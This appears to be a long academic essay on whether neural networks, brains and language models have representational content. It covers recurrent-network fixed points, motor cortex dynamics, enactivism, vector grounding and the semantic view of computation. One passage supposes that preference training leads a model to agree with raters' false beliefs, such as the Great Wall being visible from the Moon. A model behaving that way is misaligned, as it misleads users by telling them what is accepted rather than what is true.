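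### The three-bit memory task

Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1. Each output must show the sign of the last pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two inputs, so the network has to remember one of eight combinations of signs.

One could build such a network from three separate copies of the one-bit unit. It would have 27 fixed points, because each unit could be at 0.96, −0.96 or 0. The eight points with no unit at 0 would be stable and form the corners of a cube. Another 12 would lie on the cube's edges and have one unstable direction each.

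Sussillo and Barak trained a randomly connected network of 1,000 units. Starting from 600 states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of remembered values, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. When Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the strength of a pulse, the state came closer and closer to a saddle until it crossed to another stable point. The saddles explain why weak pulses fail to change the memory and strong ones succeed.

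The positions of the fixed points do not show which memory each one holds. To label a corner (+1, −1, +1), we also need to know which pulses lead to that state and what output the weights produce from it. The update rule alone does not provide these facts, but they are still facts about causes and effects.

### A line that adds up evidence

Some tasks require a network to remember an amount. A line attractor can do this because every point along it is a fixed point. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other. Their activations change continuously, at rates ẋ₁ and ẋ₂:

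- ẋ₁ = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)
- ẋ₂ = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Both rates are zero whenever x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither activation is negative. Suppose the network starts at (0.5, 0.5), and evidence for "left" raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount. A pulse of evidence for "left" might move the state to (0.65, 0.35), and a weaker pulse for "right" might move it back to (0.6, 0.4). The difference x₁ − x₂ is now 0.2, the sum of the changes +0.3 and −0.1, and it stays at 0.2 when the pulses stop. If a disturbance then raises both activations by 0.1, the state returns from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), and the difference is still 0.2.

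The eigenvalues explain both results. In a system that changes continuously, a displacement persists if its eigenvalue is 0 and dies out if the eigenvalue is negative. Here the eigenvalue is 0 along the line and −2 across it.

Even tiny changes to the weights can destroy an exact line attractor. If each unit inhibits the other with a weight of −0.99 instead of −1, the difference of 0.2 shrinks to 0.18 after 10 time units and to 0.07 after 100. With a weight of −1.01, the difference grows until the network reaches one end of the line. In both cases, though, the state still moves quickly to a line and only slowly along it. Ságodi and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, such a "ghost" of the attractor survives small changes. For a task that lasts 10 time units, a slow line works almost as well as an exact one.

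### Different weights, same fixed points

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested whether training leads different networks to the same solution. They combined four kinds of recurrent network with two activation functions, three sizes and four settings that penalise large weights. Training each of these 96 combinations from 30 random starting points gave 2,880 networks per task.

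On the three-bit task, the geometry of the networks' activity depended heavily on the kind of network and the activation function. To compare their dynamics, Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew a graph for each network, with its fixed points as nodes and the routes between them as links. These graphs were very similar across all the designs. The researchers excluded the networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, under 10% of the total, so the agreement was not complete.

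The result is good evidence that the fixed points explain more than the weights do, because the graph shows what the networks have in common and a list of one network's weights would not. But this doesn't count against representations, because someone who thinks the eight corners represent eight memories would also expect every network to have those corners.

### Networks that do without them

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, found that networks can also work without the usual structure. They first trained 40 ordinary networks per task, which consistently found the familiar solutions. They then trained more networks, penalizing them when their activity linearly predicted that of an ordinary network. These networks stored information in oscillations. One had no stable fixed points for any of the eight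 memories in the three-bit task. Another had a fixed point at each corner, but none was stable.

The unusual networks were generally slightly less accurate under their training conditions, but they did better in some harder tests, including one that required storing an angle for a long time despite strong noise.

In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) reached similar networks by gradually changing the weights of ordinary ones, which suggests that the penalty did not force the earlier networks into a remote and artificial solution. They chose changes that barely affected the output and corrected any errors that arose. In one 64-unit network, the eight fixed points disappeared while accuracy on the three-bit task stayed above 99.9%. Its hidden state kept moving within eight separate regions, mostly in directions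 that the output weights ignore.

The fixed points therefore explain how a particular network does the task, but not how any network must do it. Oscillations and slow drift are dynamics too, so the new networks don't refute dynamical explanation. But they show that all the successful networks keep the eight possible pasts distinct in a way their output weights can use, and equations for a single network leave out this shared feature. This partly answers Chemero's question about what another description adds once we have the equations. A description of this shared feature need not be representational, though, because a causal mediator can also carry the effect of past pulses to later outputs.

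Training may explain much of the agreement among ordinary networks. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a network that must reproduce a number after a delay. Gradient descent favours small weights, and the solution with the smallest weights holds the number in one persistent pattern, much like a line attractor. A network that minimises activity instead passes the number along a chain of patterns and amplifies it just before the output is due. For 100 units and a delay of 10 time units, their formula gives the chain a total activity of about 0.3, compared with at least 10 for holding the value 1 throughout the delay. But the chain needs much larger weights and is more sensitive to noise.

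Even with ordinary training, recurrent networks solve some tasks in different ways. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained recurrent networks to recognise what users were asking for, and found that the number and type of fixed points depended on the kind of network and its settings. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several types of solution for each task it examined, and some of the differences appeared only when the networks had to work outside their training conditions.

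### Motor cortex: movement codes or a pattern generator?

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the motor cortex, which helps to control voluntary movement. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, write the two views as equations:

- On the **coding view**, r(t) = f(m₁(t), …, mₙ(t)). The neurons' firing rates r depend on movement parameters m, such as the direction of the hand or the activity of a muscle.
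- On the **dynamical view**, τḣ(t) = f(h(t)) + s(t). The population's state h changes according to its own present value and an input s, and τ sets how quickly it changes.

Many neurons fire more for movements in a certain direction. But a single neuron can respond to several movement parameters at once and change its response over time, which makes it hard to say what it codes for. On the dynamical view, this is unsurprising because each neuron contributes to a pattern that drives the muscles and need not stand for any parameter.

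In 2012 the neuroscientist Mark Churchland and colleagues reported that motor cortex activity rotates. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, a critical paper, gives their equation as Ẋ = M_skew X, where X is the population's activity and the matrix M_skew makes that activity always change at right angles to its present value. With two neurons, the activity travels in a circle. If a full turn takes half a second, the second neuron peaks an eighth of a second after the first. The equation has no input, so the starting activity determines all later activity.

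*When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models* describes evidence that activity specific to a coming movement appears well before the movement starts, which would let inputs set the starting state. According to Almani and colleagues, this preparatory activity lies in directions that don't directly affect the muscles, which explains why the animal can prepare without moving.

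The best evidence that Almani and colleagues describe comes from experiments that disrupt neural activity. Mice had to wait before licking in an instructed direction, and experimenters used light to disrupt activity in a motor area during the wait. The activity then either recovered or switched to the state for the other direction, in which case the mouse licked the wrong way. Similarly, the one-bit unit recovers from a weak pulse but flips if the pulse is strong enough.

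The rotations themselves are weaker evidence. When neurons peak one after another and their activity changes smoothly, that activity can trace a circle whatever causes the sequence. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes the rotations to waves of activity that spread across the cortex. Researchers have applied the same analysis to the visual and prefrontal cortex, and to tasks such as estimating time.

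Rotations also do not accompany every movement. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* replicated them while monkeys reached in eight directions, but found them weak or absent when monkeys grasped objects. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* studied two people who controlled a device with their motor cortex activity. They could sustain the activity when the task required it, which they could not have done if the pattern simply played out once started.

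Other studies suggest that the pattern depends on continuing input. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports an experiment in which a sudden load pushed monkeys' arms off position. Rotations appeared in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the limb, so they may belong to a loop that includes the body. In *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026) built networks that combined artificial connections with recorded firing rates. These networks reproduced the recorded activity when outside input drove them throughout the reach. Such input can therefore produce the activity, although a good fit does not prove that it does so in the brain.

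If the input s matters throughout a movement, proponents of the dynamical view have to explain what it contributes, which may be information about the target or the position of the arm. Almani and colleagues allow that some neurons represent external parameters while others shape the computation. Evidence against simple movement codes is therefore not evidence that motor cortex has no representations.

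### Does a position on the line represent the evidence?

Suppose the two-unit network has received its evidence and remains at (0.6, 0.4). Several earlier tests suggest that this position represents the total. It persists after the evidence ends, and a later unit can use it to choose between left and right. It can also be wrong. If the difference has decayed from 0.2 to 0.07, we can explain a mistaken choice by saying that the network underestimated the evidence for "left".

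Ramsey has a reason to accept that the line attractor's states represent totals of evidence. He thinks we can understand a component as an adder only if its states stand for numbers, and the line attractor adds up evidence. Equal amounts of evidence move the state equal distances, so the relations between positions match the relations between totals. A thermostat's strip doesn't keep a total in this way, because it responds only to the present temperature.

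On the other hand, water in a bucket also adds up rainfall and stays there when the rain stops. If a full bucket tips and pulls a shutter closed, the water level mediates between the rain and the shutter, but we don't need to say that it represents the rain. The two-unit network's equations likewise predict its choice from the pulses, including any mistaken choice due to decay. The equations don't establish that the decay itself is a mistake, because a network that gradually forgets old evidence may be doing what it should if that evidence is unreliable.

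It is also unclear whether trained networks work like the two-unit example. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) re-examined a 100-unit network that decides whether a sensory input is positive or negative. Earlier work had explained it with a line attractor, which they call a heuristic. They found a slow curve that leads to a single stable point when the input is off. When the input is on, the curve has a stable point for each choice and an unstable point between them. The input moves the unstable point, and the choice depends on which side of that point the network's state begins. The network can therefore choose correctly even if the input at first pushes the state the wrong way, so the state's position on the curve need not be a running total.

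Researchers could test whether the position records a total by giving a network the same pulses in different orders. If it does, the order should make no difference. A representational description would be even more useful if several later processes relied on that total, such as one that makes the choice and another that determines when to stop collecting evidence. For a network with a single output, the mediator description predicts as much as the representational one.

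### From recurrent networks to language models

Fixed-point analysis does not apply directly to ordinary transformers, the usual design for language models. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes from layer to layer. A state that one layer leaves unchanged may still change in the next.

Researchers can still follow a hidden state's path through the layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers. A few dimensions captured much of the movement, and the states tended to correct themselves after a disturbance. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits a linear rule for each topic to the changes between layers, building on evidence that neighbouring layers are almost linearly related. But *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) finds that paths during reasoning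 oscillate rather than flow smoothly towards attractors, and *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) concludes that the movement "under-determines the computation". None of this work explains a model's answers as well as the eight fixed points explain three-bit memory.

The approach works better on looped language models, which pass the hidden state through the same group of layers many times. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models on 256 mathematics problems. In three of them, each layer in the loop approached its own fixed point, so the hidden state ended up repeating the same cycle, while in the fourth, Ouro, it kept drifting.

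Feeding the prompt back in on every loop is one cause of stability. In a simplified, linear version of the update, a model that doesn't do this multiplies its old state by 1 on each loop, so differences between states never die out. In a version of Llama converted to looping, the largest multiplying factor was 0.48, which would shrink a difference to under 3% of its original size in five loops. Blayney and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that unstable models fail when they run for more loops than in training, a practical prediction that comes from the dynamics.

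These fixed points have a different role from those in the three-bit network. That network has eight fixed points for the same zero input, so its state can store information about past inputs. A looped model receives the prompt on every loop, so it doesn't need its fixed point to store the prompt. Reaching a fixed point may just mean that the computation has finished. Some looped models also show orbits and drifts, and *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) says it is unclear whether these help with the computation or merely delay settling.

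State-space models such as Mamba are closer to traditional recurrent networks because they update a hidden state with every token, but their recurrence is linear. If a unit multiplies its old value by 0.9 at each step, a token's effect falls to 35% after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. With no input, the unit's only fixed point is 0, so it can't hold a bit as the tanh unit does. Mamba reduces the problem by adjusting what it keeps according to the input, although *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that a token's influence still decays exponentially with distance.

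Researchers have learned more about the contents of Mamba's memory by decoding its hidden state than by looking for attractors. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) trained models to recall values paired with keys. The hidden state had no clear pattern, but projecting it onto the vocabulary revealed the stored pairs. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) searched the recurrent state for concepts that a prompt only implies, such as Washington when the prompt mentions "the US state where the Space Needle is located". For Mamba-2, reading the recurrent state worked better than the alternatives on every group of tests. As with probing, this doesn't show that the model uses the concept, but the equations for the state's decay would not have revealed that it contained Washington.

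## Enactivism and the claim that basic minds have no content

We can describe how a recurrent network remembers with equations that leave out content, but that doesn't mean the network has no content. Radical enactivists make the stronger claim that simple minds have none. They think nothing in nature gives a frog's inner states conditions under which those states would be true or accurate. On their view, such conditions arise only among people who share practices such as language.

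### Two enactivisms

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that a living thing brings forth a meaningful world through its own activity, and denied that cognition consists in building inner copies of a ready-made world. Enactivists often illustrate this with a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The sugar molecules would exist without the bacterium, but they are food only because its metabolism can use them, and food matters to it because it will die without any. Enactivists call this way of relating to the world sense-making. The body is therefore more than a source of inputs. Thompson (2018), reviewing Hutto and Myin's *Evolving Enactivism*, explains that embodied approaches treat the body as a proper part of the cognitive system.

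Hutto and Myin share the emphasis on action, but in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2012) they add that basic minds have no content at all. They still accept that a frog's strike is aimed at a fly. In *Evolving Enactivism*, they call this directedness "Ur-intentionality" and hold that it doesn't require content. The claim that basic minds have no content also counts against some of their allies' views, such as sensorimotor theories, which explain perception partly by a perceiver's implicit knowledge of how things would look if she moved. Roberts (2013), in a review also titled *Radicalizing Enactivism*, reports that Hutto and Myin think such theories make perception too intellectual.

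### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin call their main argument the hard problem of content. Its steps are:

1. A state has content only if there are conditions under which it would be true or accurate.
2. Covariation between the state and something in the world does not supply such conditions.
3. Biological function does not supply them either.
4. Basic minds have nothing else that could supply them, so they have no content.
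5. Shared social practices do supply them, so content arises with those practices.

Some defenders of representation reject the demand for truth or accuracy. In a comment on a summary by Hutto and Myin, Carl Sachs points to the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between e-representations, which track the environment, and i-representations, which depend on a state's role inside a system, such as in inference. A cricket's AN2 neuron could be an e-representation without being an i-representation. But if tracking requires only covariation, Ramsey can call AN2 a relay. A better reply is that accuracy doesn't require anything like a sentence. A map can be more or less accurate, so an animal could have states with accuracy conditions without any grasp of truth. We would still need to explain where those conditions come from.

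Covariation alone doesn't explain content. Smoke covaries with fire but can't misrepresent it. In Roberts's summary of Hutto and Myin's argument, we can use a reliable correlation to predict when a state will occur, but not to determine what it means. Hutto and Myin add that anyone who thinks information is more than covariation has to accept it as an irreducible property of nature.

Roberts is surprised that the book doesn't discuss Fodor's more sophisticated causal theory. When a woman takes a small fox for a cat, the fox causes a "cat" thought only because cats cause such thoughts. If she learned to tell foxes from cats, foxes would stop causing these thoughts but cats would not. Fodor concludes that the thoughts are about cats and that the ones foxes cause are errors. This supplies a standard of accuracy, but perhaps too easily. A vending machine may accept worthless metal discs only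 because its makers built it to accept coins of the same size. They could make it reject the discs and still accept coins. By Fodor's reasoning, its coin switch represents coins and misrepresents the discs as coins.

### Can function supply accuracy?

Teleosemantic theories, including Dretske's, make content depend on function, and they offer the strongest reply to the hard problem. Miłkowski thinks naturalistic theories of this general kind solved it decades ago. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, illustrate the reply with neurons in the visual cortex that evolved to detect edges. Some drawings make people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there. If the neurons fire at such a drawing, they fail to perform their function and so misrepresent.

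Hutto and Myin can answer that something can fail at its function without being wrong about anything, as a heart does when it stops pumping blood. They also argue that biology can't determine how a state represents its target. Natural selection favoured crickets that steered away from bats, but those bats were also flying predators and sources of ultrasound. We can't tell from this history which of these descriptions, if any, gives the content of AN2's firing.

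A teleosemanticist can reply that AN2, unlike a heart, has the function of carrying information, so its failures are failures to match the world. On the choice of description, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about whether content is exactly determinate are misguided if theories of content are scientific explanations. A scientist may not need to decide between "bat" and "flying predator" to explain why the cricket turned.

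Denying content also makes perception harder to explain. Roberts points out that if perception has no accuracy conditions, it is hard to distinguish an illusion from seeing things as they are, or to explain how an animal keeps track of an object's real size as its appearance changes. Hutto and Myin say that things can look a certain way to a perceiver without the perceiver representing them as being that way, but Roberts thinks they describe this alternative in too little detail.

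The two sides are closer than they seem, because Hutto and Myin keep much of teleosemantics under the name "teleosemiotics", in which an organism's history explains which features of the world it responds to. If a frog snaps at a pellet, both sides can say the strike went wrong, but they disagree about whether an inner state was also inaccurate. We can use Ramsey's challenge to ask what that inaccuracy would explain. For a single reflex, it may explain nothing beyond the failed strike. But if a rat is wrong about which way it is facing, one inaccurate state could explain a series of wrong turns.

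### How could social practices create content?

Saying that content arises from social practices risks circularity. *Evolving Enactivism* sets out three propositions that together create the problem: taking part in social practices requires cognition, cognition requires intentionality (directedness at something), and intentionality requires content. If all three were true, people would need content before they could take part in the practices that create it. Hutto and Myin reject the third, because they hold that Ur-intentionality, which is directedness without content, lets people take part. Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, also reject the idea that intentionality always involves content.

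This avoids the circle, but it doesn't explain how practices create accuracy conditions. Perhaps they do so through correction. When a child calls a fox a cat, adults correct her, and she eventually applies the same standard to other people and to herself. Yet a sceptic could describe this as causes and trained responses, just as Hutto and Myin describe the frog. Roberts makes the related complaint that they set very high standards for other theories of content and say comparatively little about their own.

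In *Content, Control and Display*, Sterelny reverses the order of explanation. He suggests that representations came first, and that our practices of interpreting one another grew out of their increasingly complex control of behaviour. Another objection, from within enactivism, is Moyal-Sharrock's argument in *From Deed to Word* that practices involving content are a further extension of action and don't create a different kind of mind.

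### Robots without a central model

Hutto and Myin say that neural activity influences and mediates an organism's responses without representing anything. This is close to Krakauer and Ramsey's view of causal mediators. Hutto and Myin build on the philosopher Rosa Cao's argument that a single neuron receives almost no content. Cao suggests that the signals it receives would mean, at most, something like "I'm active!" Hutto and Myin go further and deny that any neural activity has content.

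The roboticist Rodney Brooks showed in practice how much mediation can do. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that operated in ordinary offices without supervision. Earlier robots typically built a model of the room, planned a route through it and then moved. Brooks instead divided each robot into "activity producers" that ran in parallel, each connected to the world through sensing and action. One might avoid obstacles while another made the robot wander, and they needed no shared map.

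Herbert, the can-collecting robot, shows how separate activities can add up to a task. One part of Herbert steered it towards things shaped like cans. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without receiving any message that a can was near. The hand closed when something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. If someone put a can in the hand, Herbert took it as if it had found the can itself. Each part acted in response to the state of the world, so no part needed a record of the whole task.

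Herbert's sensors are receptors, and Ramsey would call them relays, but the robot still produces a sequence of different actions that looks purposeful. It therefore supports enactivism better than the Watt governor does. It doesn't show that intelligence never needs representations, and Brooks didn't claim that it did. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study, quotes his later clarification that such robots can have "representations which are partial models of the world". He objected to the detailed central models and explicit goals of traditional AI.

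### Problems that seem to need representations

Herbert can respond to a can in front of it, but it can't plan to collect the cans from next week's party. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry". They included problems whose target is absent, imaginary or merely possible, and problems whose target is present but whose instances have no simple physical property in common. A rare stamp, a gold ring and a signed photograph are all valuable, for example, but no simple sensor could detect their value.

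The two kinds of problem challenge enactivism in different ways. To pick out valuable things, a system has to treat very different inputs alike, and Clark and Toribio think this requires an inner state that stands for what those inputs share. Ramsey could accept that the inputs produce a common state but call it a relay with complicated causes. The arc unit in the image network also responds alike to many different patterns of pixels, and that wasn't enough to make it a representation.

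Absent targets are harder for anti-representationalists to explain. They can say that a past encounter changed the system, which now behaves appropriately without containing a stand-in for what it encountered. The one-bit recurrent unit shows that this is possible, since its present state depends on a pulse that has ended. But it is less clear how this reply would cover new combinations, such as a plan for a trip to an unfamiliar city.

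Hutto and Myin can attribute much human planning to minds that have gained content through language. Neumann (2026), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, instead allows that behaviour-based robots can do without representations but argues that humans need them because of how our memory works. Either way, animals without language remain a problem. In the experiment that rewarded place-cell activity during sleep, mice later headed for a place they had not been in when they received the reward. Radical enactivists can call the cells mediators, but they still have to explain why the mice's behaviour was directed at that particular place.

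In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) concluded that scepticism about representation went further than the evidence justified, but they thought the challenge was useful because it revealed a continuum of degrees and types of representation. Herbert's beam sensor would be near one end, and a map that lets an animal plan a new route would be much further along.

### What enactivists say about language models

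Successors to *The Embodied Mind* tend to deny that a language model makes sense of anything for itself, because it has no metabolism to maintain and does not die if it answers badly. *Transforming Agency* (2024) argues that language models are not autonomous agents. On this account, ChatGPT is more like a talking library than a person with something to say, because a model doesn't produce and maintain itself through its own activity or generate its own norms or goals.

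In an ordinary conversation, both people help to create the meaning. Enactivists call this process participatory sense-making. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) denies that conversations with language models are of this kind, because the models lack true linguistic agency. It classes these conversations instead as "susceptive" sense-making, in which the person does more to sustain the exchange. Reading a novel may be another example.

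This is a plausible account of how people experience chatbots, but it doesn't settle whether a model's states have content. A system may need to have something at stake to care about the answer to a question, but it doesn't obviously follow that it needs this to have accurate or inaccurate states. A map can be accurate with nothing at stake, though it does depend on people who make and use it.

### Is human text a social practice?

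Hutto and Myin's theory connects content with shared practices, which suggests a different test for language models. Models learn from an enormous record of people making claims, challenging them and correcting each other. This raises the question of whether learning from the record could count as taking part in the practices.

Learning to predict text doesn't seem to be enough for content. It rewards a model for expecting what people wrote, whether or not it was true. If every document in the training data said that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, training would make the model more likely to predict "Rome". The model also learns how people correct each other, but nobody corrects it for making false claims during this training.

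Later training is closer to participation, because people compare the model's answers and reward the better ones. But people also correct guide dogs, and Hutto and Myin wouldn't say that correction alone gives dogs content. A participant must be able to apply the standard as well as respond to it. Language models can do something like applying a standard when they find a mistake in a user's argument or withdraw a claim after seeing evidence against it.

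Hutto and Myin could object that participation requires Ur-intentionality, which a model lacks because it isn't an organism. But they explain this directedness by a history that includes individual learning as well as evolution, so they would need to say why a model's training can't play the same role. Their theory therefore counts less clearly against content in language models than older enactivism does, though it gives no reason to attribute content to a model before it takes part in some practice.

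### Coelho Mollo and Millière: content without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can have content of their own, without a body or senses. They start from a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols and never to the things they stand for. A language model seems to be in the same position, except that it works with vectors.

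Adding sensory data doesn't automatically solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything people sense and do throughout their lives. A model that learned to predict these recordings could connect the word "football" with images of a pitch and the movements of kicking. But it would still be learning from recordings of people's encounters with the world rather than from its own. We would have to explain what made its sensory states about footballs, just as we do for words.

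Their two conditions for a state to be about something in the world are close to Dretske's. The state must carry information about the thing, even if only indirectly, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

Text can satisfy the first condition because its authors live in the world and write about it. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Harnad replied in *Vector Grounding?* (2023) that learning through words requires some direct grounding first. A blind woman can learn about colours from other people, but she already connects many other words with things she has touched and heard. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a model's states must connect with things in the world and not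 just with other representations, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. Harnad identifies a real difference between people and models, but whether it matters depends on whether information and history are enough for content, as Coelho Mollo and Millière maintain.

For the second condition, they appeal mainly to training on human preferences. If raters compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one, training makes the preferred answers more likely. It preserves internal states that track the facts because those states help the model give true answers. When the model still makes things up, its states fail at something training selected them to do, so they misrepresent.

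One difficulty is that training rewards answers that raters accept, whether or not they are true. If most raters wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model will do better by agreeing. Its states might therefore have the function of tracking raters' beliefs. The cricket raised the same problem, but researchers can reduce it here by using rewards that don't depend on opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests. In a later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots whose training links perception and action to success in the physical world. By contrast, attaching an unchanged language model to a robot's body adds nothing to the content of the model's states.

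They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in limited domains. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier games' moves. Researchers found directions in its activation space that tracked whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When the researchers changed a piece's owner in the model's activations, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is stronger evidence than the argument from raters, because a single change to the board the model supposedly represents affects which moves it treats as legal, as a change to a real board would.

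Hutto and Myin would still deny that information and selection are enough for accuracy. A reader of the summary, Wojciech Kryszak, points out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple controllers to guide successful behaviour. Thermostats are therefore as much a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière as for Dretske.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that models are already impressive before a relatively minor stage of training, so it would be odd if that stage were what gave them content. *The Vector Grounding Problem* replies that content and impressive abilities are separate, since even simple organisms can have states with content. But the more separate they are, the less a model's content helps to explain what it can do.

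Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but on their view its states would have no content, because nothing had selected them. Their theory may answer the hard problem of content, but it doesn't show that content plays the role Ramsey asks about. In an accidental copy of Othello-GPT, changing a piece's owner would alter the predicted moves exactly as in the original, even though, on this theory, nothing in the copy would represent the board.

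## Computation without representation

An accidental copy of Othello-GPT would choose the same moves as the original, so it seems to perform the same computation whether or not its states have content. Jerry Fodor would have disagreed, since his slogan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, was that there is "no computation without representation". On this semantic view, a system computes only if it processes states that stand for something. If Fodor was right, anyone who says that a network computes must also say that it represents. Otherwise, anti-representationalists could describe everything a network computes without mentioning content, and could keep the computational explanations that van Gelder wanted to replace.

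### Digits without meanings

The semantic view fits familiar cases, because calculators, laptops and people doing sums all use symbols that mean something. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), the philosopher Oron Shagrir also uses it to explain why we say that laptops and nervous systems compute but stomachs and hurricanes don't, since only laptops and nervous systems have representations.

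Piccinini also distinguishes systems that compute from those that don't, but without appealing to representation. On his mechanistic account, a system computes if it has the function of transforming medium-independent vehicles according to a rule, whether or not the vehicles represent anything. Vehicles are medium-independent if the rule depends only on differences between them and not on what they are made of. An abacus works equally well with wooden or glass beads, but a stomach doesn't compute, because digestion depends on the chemical makeup of food.

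In a digital computer, the vehicles are strings of digits. A digit here is a kind of state that a given processor always treats the same way. Dewhurst's *Rejecting the Received View* defends the mechanistic account and argues that a voltage in a computer is an instance of a digit rather than a representation of one.

Sprevak objects that we need representational content to tell whether two computers perform the same computation. If one machine adds with electrical signals and another with marbles, Sprevak thinks they perform the same computation because the signals and the marbles stand for the same numbers. Dewhurst replies that the machines perform the same computation only if their internal parts are organised in the same way. Sprevak also imagines a computer that chooses chess moves and another, identical inside, that predicts share prices. Dewhurst thinks these computers perform the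 same computation, which people use for two purposes.

That answer works well for the chess computer, because an engineer who examined only the two processors couldn't tell which one played chess. It works less well for the adding machines. If their parts are organised differently, Dewhurst has to say that they perform different computations, although both add. He could say that they compute the same function in different ways, but then he needs some way of matching marbles with voltages, which is what Sprevak used content to do.

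### One gate, two functions

The standard difficulty for the mechanistic account involves a device with two inputs and one output, which outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The device is an AND gate if we label 5 volts as 1 and an OR gate if we label 0 volts as 1.

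| Input a | Input b | Output | If 5 V is 1 | If 0 V is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The fourth column is the truth table for AND, and the fifth is the truth table for OR. The voltages fit both columns equally well.

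Arithmetic has the same problem. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir point out that an adder becomes a multiplier if we take each state that stood for x to stand for 2^x instead. Adding 2 and 3 to get 5 then becomes multiplying 4 by 8 to get 32. People who used slide rules multiplied this way, by adding lengths on a logarithmic scale and reading off the product.

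This matters for Ramsey, who counts the states of an adder as genuine representations because we can't otherwise see how the adder helps a calculator multiply 23 by 57. But under the other reading, the same component multiplies, and using it 23 times raises a number to the 23rd power. Its causes and effects are the same under both readings, so we need to know what the whole calculator is for before we can say that its inner states stand for 57 and 114.

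A device's computation can also be indeterminate before anyone assigns numbers to its states. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device with three voltage ranges. Its output is high (7–10 volts) if exactly one input is high, low (0–3 volts) if both inputs are low, and medium (4–6 volts) in every other case. If we group medium with high and label that group 1, the device computes OR. If we instead group medium with low and label high 1, it computes exclusive OR, whose output is 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

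### What settles the function?

A physical system can implement several computations at once in the same physical properties, so something else must determine which one it performs. Sprevak and Shagrir answer that representational content does. Shagrir (2020), in *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, calls this the "master argument" for the semantic view.

Shagrir's best example is a gate between two pressure sensors and a robot arm. The gate outputs a high voltage if either input is high. In one set-up, a high voltage stands for pressure, and the arm moves if either sensor detects pressure. In the other, a low voltage stands for pressure, and the arm moves only if both sensors detect it. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir argues that the gate computes OR in the first case and AND in the second, because those are the functions that explain how the arm moves.

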